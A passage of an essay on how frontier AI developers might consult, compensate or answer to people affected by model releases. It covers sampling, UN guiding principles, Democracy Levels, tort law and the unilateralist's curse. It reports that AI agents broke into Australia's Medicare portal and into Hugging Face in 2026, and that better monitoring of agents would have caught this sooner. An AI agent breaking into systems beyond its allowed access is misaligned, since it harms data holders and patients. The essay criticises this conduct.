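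A bigger random sample helps, but it is inefficient for studying a small group. To get the group's margin of error down to 5 points, the developer would need about 385 of its members, which would require a random sample of more than 19,000 people. It would do better to recruit those 385 people separately. Anthropic did something similar for the least populous US states by setting a target for each one. Even so, it got only 232 responses in Alaska, and its margin in Wyoming was 9 points.

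The problem is worse for a global sample. Two million farmers who share a language make up about one in 4,000 of the world's people, so a random sample of 1,000 people would have a nearly 80% chance of including none of them.

Interviewing more of the same kinds of people can't correct for leaving others out. All 80,508 of Anthropic's interviewees had chosen to use Claude, and about 23,000 lived in North America, compared with about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. A random sample of humanity that large would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, but that figure doesn't apply to a sample selected this way.

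Small groups can also lose out once they are in the sample. Moats and Ganguly warn that larger blocs of voters can silence marginal groups, and that organisers may use the wrong language or assume they already know what such a group worries about. One possible remedy, based on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule about stakes, is to report the group's answers separately and give them more weight on the questions that affect it most.

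### The United Nations standard

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They are not legally binding, but many governments and companies accept them as the basic standard for how businesses should treat the people they affect. Under Principle 18, a company should identify the harm it might do to human rights and meaningfully consult the groups it might affect, with an effort that suits its size and the circumstances.

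The official commentary adds that companies should consult people directly, taking account of language and other barriers. If they can't, they should consider reasonable alternatives, such as consulting credible, independent experts, including human rights defenders and others from civil society. The commentary also lists a product launch as one occasion for a new assessment.

A company can turn to experts instead of affected people only if consulting those people is impossible, not just inconvenient. Nobody can consult people not yet born, so a developer has to rely on experts there. It can't consult every nurse in Nigeria, but it can consult some. The right expert also depends on the harm. METR knows a great deal about models, but an organisation of Nigerian health workers would be a better source on what happens when a hospital there loses its records.

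Companies seem to fall well short of the standard. Popken and Raman report in *Building LLMs?* (2026) that most language model developers that assess human rights risks at all do so only when building a model into a product. No company they spoke with said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once.

### What local people notice

Popken and Raman interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about language models in law, journalism and education. People in poorer countries tended to use the models for more ambitious work than people in richer ones did, often because there were too few lawyers or teachers, so the models could do both more good and more harm there. A developer that tested its model only on how American lawyers use it would miss much of this.

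Some of the harm would fall on non-users. In Singapore, people use a chatbot to prepare for small claims tribunals, where nobody has a lawyer. If it gives one side wrong information about the law, the other side may have to answer a claim that should never have gone ahead. Popken and Raman's evidence is limited because they spoke mainly to professionals, many of whom used the models themselves. They also did not ask developers to predict the answers, so the interviews don't show how many of these risks developers would have thought of.

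Moats and Ganguly came closer to testing that in a small discussion with teachers in Kolkata. They expected the teachers to object that ChatGPT's examples were too Western, and asked about a quiz question featuring a quick brown fox. The teachers didn't mind the fox, but one worried that if teachers all over the country used ChatGPT to write quizzes, students would learn to predict the questions. The group was informal and came from the researchers' personal contacts, so it is weak evidence about Indian teachers in general. But one teacher was enough to point out a problem that the two researchers had missed, even though they had thought about the subject a great deal.

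Local testers have also found failures in the models. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) describes how the organisation and local groups in Sri Lanka asked models practical questions about the 2025 local elections. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included local details. In India, the organisation and its partners collected more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages on health, farming, education and law. People checked the models' answers more than 100,000 times.

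The Collective Intelligence Project says such tests consistently reveal failures that conventional safety testing misses, and that they influenced developers' release planning in 2025. It runs the tests, so it has an interest in presenting them as useful, and it does not identify a release that changed. Most of the tests measured how well models serve their users. A developer could have the same testers check whether criminals can get a model to write convincing fraud messages in those 11 languages, which would do more for people who never use the model.

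### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore, a political theorist, proposed in August 2026 that the whole world should help write a constitution for AI. Developers would start by using their own chatbots, which already reach hundreds of millions of people, to ask people worldwide what they want AI to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months, with separate results for each region so that disagreements stayed visible.

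Next, people from around the world would discuss the draft online, with AI systems moderating. Participants could correct the models' reasoning and replace the draft's recommendations. In the last and slowest tier, countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, could then amend or replace the earlier drafts. No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often break but campaigners can still cite against them.

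The order of the tiers disadvantages non-users, because the fastest tier would hear from people who use chatbots, and the people it is most likely to miss would have to wait for the slower ones. Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but notes that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. However, American women waited more than 130 years after the US constitution took effect for a nationwide right to vote. A patient whose hospital might lose its records next month needs to be heard sooner. Developers could reduce the problem by paying local organisations to interview people without internet access during the first tier.

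A constitution would also give little guidance on whether to release a given model in March or May. It could still settle some questions in advance, for example with a rule that no developer should publish the weights of a model that can break into hospital computer systems unaided.

### Six levels of public power

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels measure how much power a company has given away, from 0, where the company decides alone, to 5, where the public also controls the procedure. The examples below apply the levels to releases.

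| Level | What the public does | Example for a release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Executives decide who gets early access |
| 1 | Gives advice when the company wants it | A panel recommends giving clinics access, and executives do as they think best |
| 2 | Makes a decision that stands unless the company vetoes it by a procedure set beforehand | Clinics get access unless the company gives one of the agreed reasons for refusing |
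| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Clinics get access, provided this is legal and technically possible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition occurs | A panel meets each time a model reaches a listed danger level |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such panels work | Public bodies that check one another set the panels' rules |

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's 2023 exercise and Meta's forums on AI at level 1. A company can use different levels for different decisions, and they mention release decisions as a possible use of level 2. A higher level can be worse, because a binding decision by a badly informed or unrepresentative panel could do more damage than advice from it. They therefore also assess how well a process works, whether the public trusts it, and whether the company can commit itself to the result.

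They think the moral case for sharing power is strongest when a decision harms or benefits third parties, when they can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Releasing a powerful hacking model meets all three conditions. But the levels only measure how much power a panel has, and a developer also has to decide whom the panel should represent. A panel of Americans with full control over releases would give the nurse in Lagos no more say than she has now.

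### Objections and replies

Critics of these exercises say that companies choose the questions and can ignore the answers. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* observes that OpenAI's 2023 programme asked about matters that AI laboratories would rather not settle themselves, such as how a chatbot should treat public figures. The programme left out who decides on releases and who gets the money. Drawing on Hanna Pitkin, the essay adds that a group chosen because it resembles the public can supply information about public opinion but has no authority to act for anyone. The public also can't hold the group to account, because it breaks up when the exercise ends. Moats and Ganguly quote a conference speaker who called such exercises "market research" unless something is at stake.

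This complaint accurately describes the record so far, but it is less convincing as an argument against asking at all, because a developer needs information to count people's interests correctly. A company can also answer much of the complaint by giving up some control. It could let participants add questions, have an independent body organise the process, and promise beforehand to publish a reply to every recommendation. An independent organiser would probably help with trust too. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, while 43% trusted independent experts.

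OpenAI had a respectable reason for keeping the final decision in 2025. Its participants had judged one prompt at a time and had not considered risks such as mass political manipulation, so adopting all their preferences might have harmed people who did not take part. Under level 2, OpenAI could still have vetoed those preferences, but only on grounds it had announced in advance.

Developers may also say that they don't have time, because good deliberation can take months and rivals may release similar models in the meantime. Ovadya and colleagues argue that deliberation need not be slow if organisers invest in better methods, and Anthropic interviewed more than 80,000 people in a week. But those were existing customers, whom it could reach through its own website. Finding clinic managers in rural Nigeria and translating the questions would take longer. A developer could do that work before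 it has a model to release, by keeping a standing panel that it can consult at short notice. It could also ask in advance about general rules, such as who should get a new security tool first. Whether an answer is worth waiting for depends on the consequences of delaying that particular release.

Another worry is that ordinary people know too little about AI to give useful answers. Siu, who has organised hundreds of such forums, replies in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that deliberation makes people better informed. The results of the forum on AI glasses support her only in part. The share of participants who could correctly describe frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%.

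Affected people's lack of technical knowledge would be a serious weakness if the developer wanted advice on how to train a model. It matters less if the developer asks them about things they already understand. A clinic manager doesn't need to know where training data comes from to explain how long her patients can manage without the computer that stores their prescriptions. Once technical staff have told her what the model does, she can explain what it would mean for the clinic.

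The most difficult objection concerns secrecy. If a developer tells thousands of people that its unreleased model can break into a certain kind of hospital system, some of them may tell criminals before anyone has fixed the system. The developer may also have commercial secrets to protect. It could discuss the most sensitive details with a small panel whose members agree to keep them confidential, as METR's reviewers do. But panel members could not then discuss those details with their neighbours or fully explain their reasons in public, so other people would have to take more on trust.

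A developer can ask most of what it needs to know without revealing secrets. Anthropic told the public what Claude Mythos Preview could do while still withholding the model, so it could also have asked clinics in Nigeria what help they would need to protect themselves, without naming any security flaws.

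## Complaint and compensation after a release

A frontier developer could propose to make release decisions alone, then answer people who complain and pay for any harm it has caused. Driving works in a similar way. Pedestrians don't vote on who may drive through their town, but a driver who carelessly hits one has to pay for the injury, and usually has insurance to cover it.

Taking complaints and paying compensation after a release would avoid several difficulties of asking people beforehand. The developer wouldn't have to predict whom the release will affect or tell thousands of people about an unreleased model. A farmer can also tell that someone has stolen his savings without having an opinion on staged release.

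### Paying people who had no vote

Robert Goodin proposed compensation as a substitute for giving almost everyone a vote on almost everything. A country could still set its own fishing quota, but international law would make it compensate foreign fishermen who lost out.

Compensation could also make a selfish company more careful. In the earlier example, insiders who gained 95 units from a release rejected a safeguard that would have reduced their gain to 85 and prevented 35 of the 40 units of fraud losses abroad. If the company had to repay all the losses, insiders would keep 95 − 40 = 55 units without the safeguard and 85 − 5 = 80 with it, so they would adopt it.

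The result depends on the share of the loss, q, that the company expects to repay. Insiders who care nothing about strangers will adopt the safeguard only if 35q is more than 10, which means q must be above about 0.29. If only one victim in five collects, they will reject it again, because they would keep 87 units without it and 84 with it.

Claims for compensation can also correct mistakes that goodwill can't. An executive who sincerely believes that a model causes little fraud abroad will learn otherwise when thousands of victims file claims, though only after they have lost money.

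Even full compensation would protect some people better than others. Courts often base part of the damages for a death on lost earnings, so killing a nurse in Lagos would usually cost a company less than killing an engineer in San Francisco. A company that took precautions in proportion to the damages it expected to pay would do less to protect the nurse. Courts generally compensate people only for wrongs, and ordinary competition doesn't count as a wrong, so a translator who loses clients to a model would probably get nothing. Goodin's proposal might cover her, but a rule that broad would also require every new supermarket to compensate local grocers who lose customers to it.

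### Whom a developer answers to

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane describe accountability as a right to hold someone to standards, judge whether they met them and impose a penalty if they did not. Accountability works after the fact, although fear of the penalty can change what people do beforehand. Grant and Keohane distinguish the view that this right belongs to the people who delegated the power, as shareholders do to a company's directors, from the view that it belongs to the people affected by its use.

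A developer can be very accountable to people with authority over it, money in it or jobs there, and hardly at all to affected non-users. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the board failed to give clear and persuasive reasons. Altman returned after investors objected and staff threatened to resign. Affected non-users had no comparable way to put pressure on either side.

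Grant and Keohane also describe ways to hold powerful organisations to account without elections, including markets, courts and damage to their reputation. People who are affected by a release but don't use the model have to rely mainly on courts and bad publicity.

### What people need to challenge a company

Cohen and Suzor use "contestability" to mean that outsiders can challenge decisions and that the people in charge respond. They argue that contestability requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and independent information.

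People need to organise because few individuals can afford to challenge a large company, and because one person's bad experience may look like an accident until others report the same thing. But Cohen and Suzor note that most procedures for challenging AI systems deal with individual complaints. Group lawsuits are also difficult, because plaintiffs often have to prove what caused their injury and some courts want a separate assessment of each person's damages. If the likely damages are low, lawyers have little reason to take the case.

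A nurse in Lagos may belong to a union that can complain for her, which is part of what she needs. Farmers who each lost money to a fake phone call are worse off, because they may not know that the same model was used to imitate all their relatives.

Separation of powers means that several people or bodies can check one another, and none can simply dismiss the rest. Cohen and Suzor give the example of a drug company whose chief executive must personally sign off when a production manager overrules a failed quality test. They think internal safety staff and ethics boards could check AI companies if they had secure jobs and no conflicts of interest. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are a partial example. A nurse abroad may benefit from their caution, but she can't make them take up her complaint. California's courts and prosecutors are more independent of the developers,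 but the prosecutors have little reason to put a Nigerian's complaint ahead of a Californian's.

People abroad lack independent information most of all. Cohen and Suzor warn against relying on a company as the only source on what its systems do, and note that companies tend to under-report incidents, especially when it is unclear which ones they must disclose. They recommend independent audits, public databases where anyone can report an incident, and a right to request company records in the public interest, like the right to request government documents.

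The Australian "robodebt" scandal shows how these conditions can work together. A government scheme wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients. Cohen and Suzor recount that people exposed it through complaints, social media campaigns, a whistleblower's disclosures to the press and class actions, along with investigations by an ombudsman, the Senate and a royal commission. The victims received debt notices from their own government, so they knew whom to blame and could use their country's institutions. A farmer defrauded with the help of a foreign company's model may have neither advantage.

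### The Medicare breach

Governments can also struggle to learn what has happened. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament.

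OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of the company's past agent runs. On September 10 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there did not notice the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

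The email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. A duty to notify victims promptly would have shortened only the delay after OpenAI knew. To learn of the breach sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better. The Australian government also needed a faster way to handle warnings, since it took more than a week to pass this warning to its own senior officials.

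OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor. But if the agent had taken medical records, patients would have gone almost 12 weeks without knowing they needed to protect themselves.

OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. The government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for poor security, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), officials also suggested a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing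 harm.

Australia could respond this way because it has a capable government and a market that developers want to keep. Albanese complained to Altman personally. A rural clinic that received the same email might have nobody able to check it, and its government might not be able to get a meeting with the developer.

### California's lawsuit

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test, became public much sooner because OpenAI announced it on July 21. Hugging Face was the direct victim, but the lawsuits that followed also concern the danger to other people.

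In September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that OpenAI considers the case without merit. The nonprofit relies on a new California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026), and a nonprofit that wasn't itself hacked may struggle to show that the breach harmed it.

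California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public, and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also seeks civil penalties (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Bonta called the incident "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

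If California wins, a court order to test models more safely could protect people everywhere. The penalties wouldn't compensate them, though, and nobody abroad can make Bonta bring a similar case about fraud in Yoruba.

Bonta can also demand information that ordinary people can't. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a formal demand for evidence about the company's incidents. But he said in November that OpenAI had not given details of dozens of other incidents. If he is right, a clinic manager writing from Nigeria has little chance of finding out whether one of them involved her clinic.

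Neither break-in resulted from a public release, so rules that apply only when a company offers a model to customers would not have covered them, and neither would a promise to compensate people for the effects of releases. California's suit covers the development and testing of models, and Australia's planned standards would also apply during development. A developer that offers compensation instead of consultation would have to cover harm from its own agents too.

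### Where compensation fails

Money can't bring back someone who died in an attack on a hospital, though it can support her children. It also can't restore a patient's privacy once criminals have copied her records. Compensation is meaningless for human extinction, because there would be nobody to pay or to judge the claim. The threat of a lawsuit is also unlikely to deter an executive who is willing to risk her own death.

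Smaller harms are often hard to trace to a model. A farmer who loses his savings to a caller using an AI imitation of his son's voice may blame the telephone company or his son. The developer may be able to find the criminals' accounts in its logs, but only if someone tells it what to look for. Promptly notifying the people affected helps when the developer discovers the harm itself. Public incident reports help with the rest, because a bank or a farmers' union can notice that hundreds of people have described the same fraud.

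Losses can also exceed what a company can pay. If a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $1 billion. But if the developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its expected payment is only $100 million. A $500 million safeguard that removed the danger would be worth its cost, but a developer that considered only the compensation it might have to pay would not buy it.

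Compulsory insurance would help ensure that victims of moderate disasters were paid, and an insurer might charge a careless developer more, but no insurer is likely to cover a trillion-dollar loss. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that when a company causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should make it pay extra damages for the risk it took. This would penalise the company while it still had money. The Hugging Face break-in might be such a case, but courts would have to estimate how close it came to something much worse, and experts could dispute that estimate for years.

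Victims abroad also need a court that will hear their case. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, victims sued the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, in the United States. A federal judge sent the cases to India, and in 1989 the company settled with the Indian government for $470 million. A Nigerian nurse who sued a developer in California could face a similar ruling. If she sued and won in Nigeria instead, she might still need an American court to enforce the judgment.

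A standing complaints body could spare many people a lawsuit. The World Bank has had one, the Inspection Panel, since 1993. Two or more people who think a Bank project has harmed or is likely to harm them can ask for an investigation without going through their government. The panel can establish whether the Bank broke its own rules, but it can't award compensation.

Frontier developers could jointly set up and fund a similar body with the power to inspect their records and pay compensation. It should accept complaints in local languages and from unions acting for their members, and the companies should not be able to dismiss its staff. If a farmers' union reported 300 fraudulent calls, the body could ask every developer to search its logs for the accounts responsible. If the criminals had run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developers would have no logs to search, so the farmers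 would be compensated only if the body covered losses that nobody could trace to a developer.

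## When internal deliberation is enough

A developer can reasonably make some release decisions on its own, but not all of them. It can't consult nurses in Lagos about every small update to a model, but it also can't rely on compensating people afterwards when a mistake could kill someone. Some people would reject this distinction because they think a company may never decide for outsiders on its own, or that it always may if it obeys the law.

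### Two absolute positions

*Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology* (Cooper, 2023) comes close to arguing that internal deliberation is never enough. Cooper argues that a small group of expert developers can't foresee the risks of a technology that whole societies use, let alone speak for everyone it affects. In Cooper's view, users and other affected people should therefore deliberate with developers about how a system works and where to deploy it.

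Part of this argument would no longer apply if developers became better at foreseeing risks. A stricter version holds that people have a right to a say even in decisions that a company would get right alone. It relies on a distinction between correct decisions and legitimate ones. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on ethics in digital health, illustrates this distinction with a criminal trial. Someone can accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate because the trial was fair, even if she thinks the verdict was wrong. Similarly, a company might release exactly the model that people abroad wanted without having had the authority to decide for them.

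Taken literally, the strict view would require a developer to consult people before correcting how its model reads dates. A developer that holds a model back while it consults people has also already made a release decision, and a clinic left unprotected in the meantime could complain that nobody asked it about the delay. Nobody can consult people who will be born in 2060, so the strict view would forbid any decision that affects them, including a decision to do nothing. Its supporters can answer that companies owe people a say only when asking is possible and the stakes justify the effort. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that internal deliberation is sometimes enough.

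The opposite view is that a company may always decide alone if it obeys the law. Ovadya and colleagues discuss a version that goes back to the economist Milton Friedman, in which companies do the most good by maximising profits for their shareholders. They reply that this may be true if companies bear the costs they impose on other people, which generally requires effective government action.

Relying on the law makes a company's duties to a nurse in Lagos depend on foreign legislators who don't answer to her, though it has the advantage that elected legislators set the limits. If a court struck down California's AI law tomorrow, developers would owe her less, although the danger to her hospital would be the same. Companies also tend to learn of new dangers before legislators do. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview to protect outsiders, but on this view it could have released the model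 once its lawyers found that no law prohibited it.

### Five conditions

Internal deliberation is easier to defend when the decision-makers would share the harm, when they have recent evidence of what the people absent from the discussion want, when the effects are small or reversible, when people disagree more about facts than about values, and when redress works. Few important releases meet all five conditions, so it matters whether meeting one can make up for failing another.

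Dulany's argument supports the first condition, since leaders who would suffer from a bad release have a reason to prevent it. The prospect of paying compensation can partly replace this incentive. But neither incentive gives the company knowledge of the affected people's lives, which Mill's well-meaning members of Parliament lacked.

The company therefore needs recent, specific evidence of what people think. In the experiments on couples, asking helped only with the questions people asked, so a 2024 survey about chatbots is poor evidence of their views on a hacking model in late 2026. A cautious trial can sometimes make up for missing evidence, though goodwill can't. In such a trial, the company releases the model to a few users, watches what happens, and stops if something goes wrong.

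A trial works only if its effects are reversible. Reversibility is probably the most useful of the five conditions, because a company that knows little about the people it affects can still undo its mistakes. But it will withdraw a model only after learning of the harm, so a release is less reversible than it looks if the people harmed have no way to report it.

Staff and outside reviewers can often settle disputes about facts, such as whether a safeguard stops a known kind of attack, but they can't settle how much danger other people should accept. Ovadya and colleagues offer a list of questions for organisations deciding how much power to share. They count a private technical matter as a reason to share less, and the usefulness of local knowledge as a reason to share more. Outside reviewers can lack that knowledge. METR, for example, can't tell a developer how long a hospital ward can manage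 on paper records. When a dispute is about values, evidence of how people weigh the trade-off can partly guide the decision, as answers from households in Ghana and Kenya did for GiveWell.

Goodin suggests that compensation can replace a vote. This supports the redress condition, but only for losses that money can make up for and for people who can bring a claim.

A company is more likely to decide correctly when it would share in any harm, has good evidence, and faces a factual question. If it decides wrongly, the damage is more limited when the decision can be reversed or the people harmed can get redress. When little is at stake, either kind of protection may be enough. When a release could kill people, reversal and redress come too late, so the company needs good evidence beforehand of what the people at risk would accept.

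The conditions can also be met for cancelling a release but not for going ahead with it. If a model might kill everyone, its developer's leaders can cancel the release without asking anyone, but their authority to go ahead is much weaker, because people disagree about how much risk to accept. A decision to withhold sometimes needs consent too, as when clinics want a security tool that the developer is withholding.

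People may still disagree with a decision that meets all five conditions. The ethicists Norman Daniels and James Sabin address this problem with an approach called accountability for reasonableness. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out the approach's four requirements. A hospital should base its decisions on reasons that fair-minded people accept as relevant, publish the decisions and reasons, let people challenge them, and have some form of regulation to ensure it does all this.

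*Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital* traces the approach to American managed care, in which insurers limit the treatment they pay for. The parallel with AI developers is fairly good, since the insurers were private organisations making decisions about other people's health. Developers probably do worst on the requirement for regulation, because each can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its original commitment to pause. Challenges are also harder to arrange than in a hospital, where a patient usually knows who refused the treatment.

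### The value of asking

Even when a developer could reasonably decide alone, asking the people affected may lead to a better decision. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that they would accept a release. Releasing the model against their will would cause a loss of 100 units, and withholding it when they would have accepted it would cause a loss of 40.

If the developer releases without asking, its expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30. If it withholds, the expected loss is 0.7 × 40 = 28. Withholding is slightly better, even though the people would probably have said yes.

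Now suppose the developer can run a consultation that gives the right answer 85% of the time, whichever answer is right, and that the developer follows the result.

| People would | Consultation finds | Chance | Developer | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 59.5% | Releases | 0 | 0 |
| Accept | Refuse | 10.5% | Withholds | 40 | 4.2 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 25.5% | Withholds | 0 | 0 |
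| Refuse | Accept | 4.5% | Releases | 100 | 4.5 |

Asking reduces the expected loss from 28 to 8.7, a gain of about 19 units before accounting for delay. If each week of delay adds 5 units of loss, a consultation is worth holding if it takes three weeks but not four.

Careful thought inside the company would provide some of this benefit. Suppose staff could guess the answer correctly 68% of the time, about as often as relatives predict patients' wishes. The expected loss would then be 58 × 0.32, about 18.6. Replacing the guess with a consultation would still reduce the loss by about 10 more units.

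A bad consultation is worth much less. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, points out that the principles Anthropic collected in 2023 included "AI should be more convenient", and blames the organisers for not explaining the task well enough. If a consultation were right only 60% of the time, it would save 4.8 units, which is less than the loss from a week's delay.

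The value of asking also depends on how much the developer already knows, so recent evidence can make internal deliberation sufficient. If the developer had good evidence of a 95% chance that people would accept the release, the 85% consultation would be worth nothing, because the developer would release whatever the result. Even after a negative result, acceptance would be likely enough that releasing had the lower expected loss.

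The developer chooses these numbers, though, and may choose badly. If it underestimated the loss from an unwanted release as 30 instead of 100, it would release without asking, and a consultation would seem to be worth only about 3.5 units. Companies that know little about the harm they cause may therefore see the least reason to consult, even though they have the most to learn from it. The calculation also assumes that everyone affected has the same opinion, so it could hide a minority that would suffer badly.

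If companies owe people a say for its own sake, the calculation leaves out part of what matters. In the 95% example, someone who holds this view would still want the developer to ask. Adding a few units to the loss for every decision made without a hearing would still let the developer override people's right to a hearing whenever delay would cause a large enough loss. Many supporters of the right would reject this. For small effects, they should probably settle for published reasons and an easy way to object. When there is a serious risk of death, respect for the people affected is a reason to ask them even if the developer feels sure of the answer.

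### The unilateralist's curse

These calculations involve one developer, but several may be making the same decision. Suppose five companies each have a similar model, and publishing the weights of any of them would do more harm than good. Each company deliberates carefully but still has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five decide correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves about a 41% chance that at least one publishes.

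*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the general formula. If N agents each have a probability p of wrongly judging an action to be good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, even if no one is selfish or biased, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

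One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia in 1859, partly to hunt them. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Better deliberation inside each developer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If all five developers halved their error rate to 5%, the chance that at least one of them wrongly published would still be 23%. Reducing that chance to 10% would require each developer to be wrong only about 2% of the time. A reviewer who found nothing wrong with any developer's procedure could therefore still have good reason to worry about the group.

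The unilateralist's curse is worst for published weights, because one company's mistaken release gives everyone a copy. Bostrom and colleagues think it is milder for actions people can undo, though undoing them takes resources and the harm may occur before anyone notices.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends that when several agents can each take an action that affects others, each should be less willing to act alone. Developers could share their evidence and reasoning, although the evidence may be dangerous to share and they may still disagree. Each could also discount its own judgment by assuming that it is the most optimistic of the group. In one of the paper's examples, the true value of an action and the error in each agent's estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one agent can act, it should go ahead when its estimate is above 0, but with four agents, each should require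 an estimate of about 1.

Or the developers could vote. If all five obeyed the majority, at least three would have to make the same mistake before anyone wrongly published, and the chance of that is under 1%. This figure depends heavily on their errors being independent, but frontier developers recruit similar people and run similar tests, so they may well be wrong together. If they were always wrong together, the chance of a bad publication would be 10% with or without a vote. Outsiders would be more likely than the developers to notice a mistake that all five had made.

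Bostrom and colleagues consider whether people who can't act themselves should also vote. They imagine three agents who can act, two of whom want to, while almost all of the millions of people affected think it would do harm. Limiting the vote to the three seems wrong. It would also exclude anyone who chose not to develop the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea, such as a company that decided against building frontier models. They leave the question open, but note that the people who can act are at least fairly easy to identify.

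The same mathematics counts against giving every affected group a veto. If ten groups each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good release, at least one would block it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this kind of problem with the Norse god Baldr, who could have left the underworld if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes the common assumption that the unilateralist's curse applies to all agents, even those that allow for their own fallibility. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents can avoid the problem, but a developer that expects a rival to publish next month has a strong incentive not to be that careful.

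*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more broadly. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a case that supports this view, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have opposed the leak. But many people outside the government might have voted for it, so the case better supports including more people in the vote than letting one company publish a dangerous model.

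### Urgency and secrecy

A company may have good reasons to decide before it asks anyone. If criminals are using a model to shut down hospitals, the developer should cut off their access that day. US government agencies face similar problems. Before adopting a rule, they normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments, but they can skip this for "good cause".

The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024) explains the three grounds on which an agency may issue a rule without first asking for public comments. Asking for comments may be impracticable because it would keep the agency from acting in time. It may be unnecessary because the matter is routine and insignificant. In rare cases it may harm the public, as it would if a developer announced an unrepaired flaw in hospital software so that people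 could comment on how to handle it.

Agencies have developed substitutes for the ordinary procedure. For routine matters, an agency can publish a final rule, allow at least 30 days for comments, and withdraw the rule if anyone raises a significant objection. In urgent or sensitive cases, it can put a rule into effect at once, invite comments, and then confirm, change or withdraw it. The Administrative Conference says other ways of involving the public may be especially important when an agency doesn't use the ordinary procedure.

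Developers could copy both substitutes, but exceptions tend to become routine. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that agencies frequently use the good-cause exception. Courts can reject an agency's excuse, but nobody can overrule a developer that calls its own launch date urgent. A company that skips consultation should therefore publish its reason and a date by which it will review the decision. A competitor's plan to release something similar shouldn't count as an emergency unless the delay would hurt people outside the company.

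Emergency medicine offers a stricter precedent. Doctors testing a treatment for severe head injuries can't get consent from unconscious patients, and often have no time to find their relatives. The FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, permits research without consent only for life-threatening conditions whose existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Researchers must consult representatives of the communities involved before the study starts, and publish information about the study both beforehand and afterwards. An independent committee monitors the results.

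*Community Consultation and Public Disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* describes community consultation as a way to show respect for people and improve the study. But *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* notes that consultation is not the community's consent and can't make an unethical study ethical. The research must also offer patients the prospect of direct benefit. A developer has a weaker excuse for acting without consent if the people it endangers have nothing to gain from the release.

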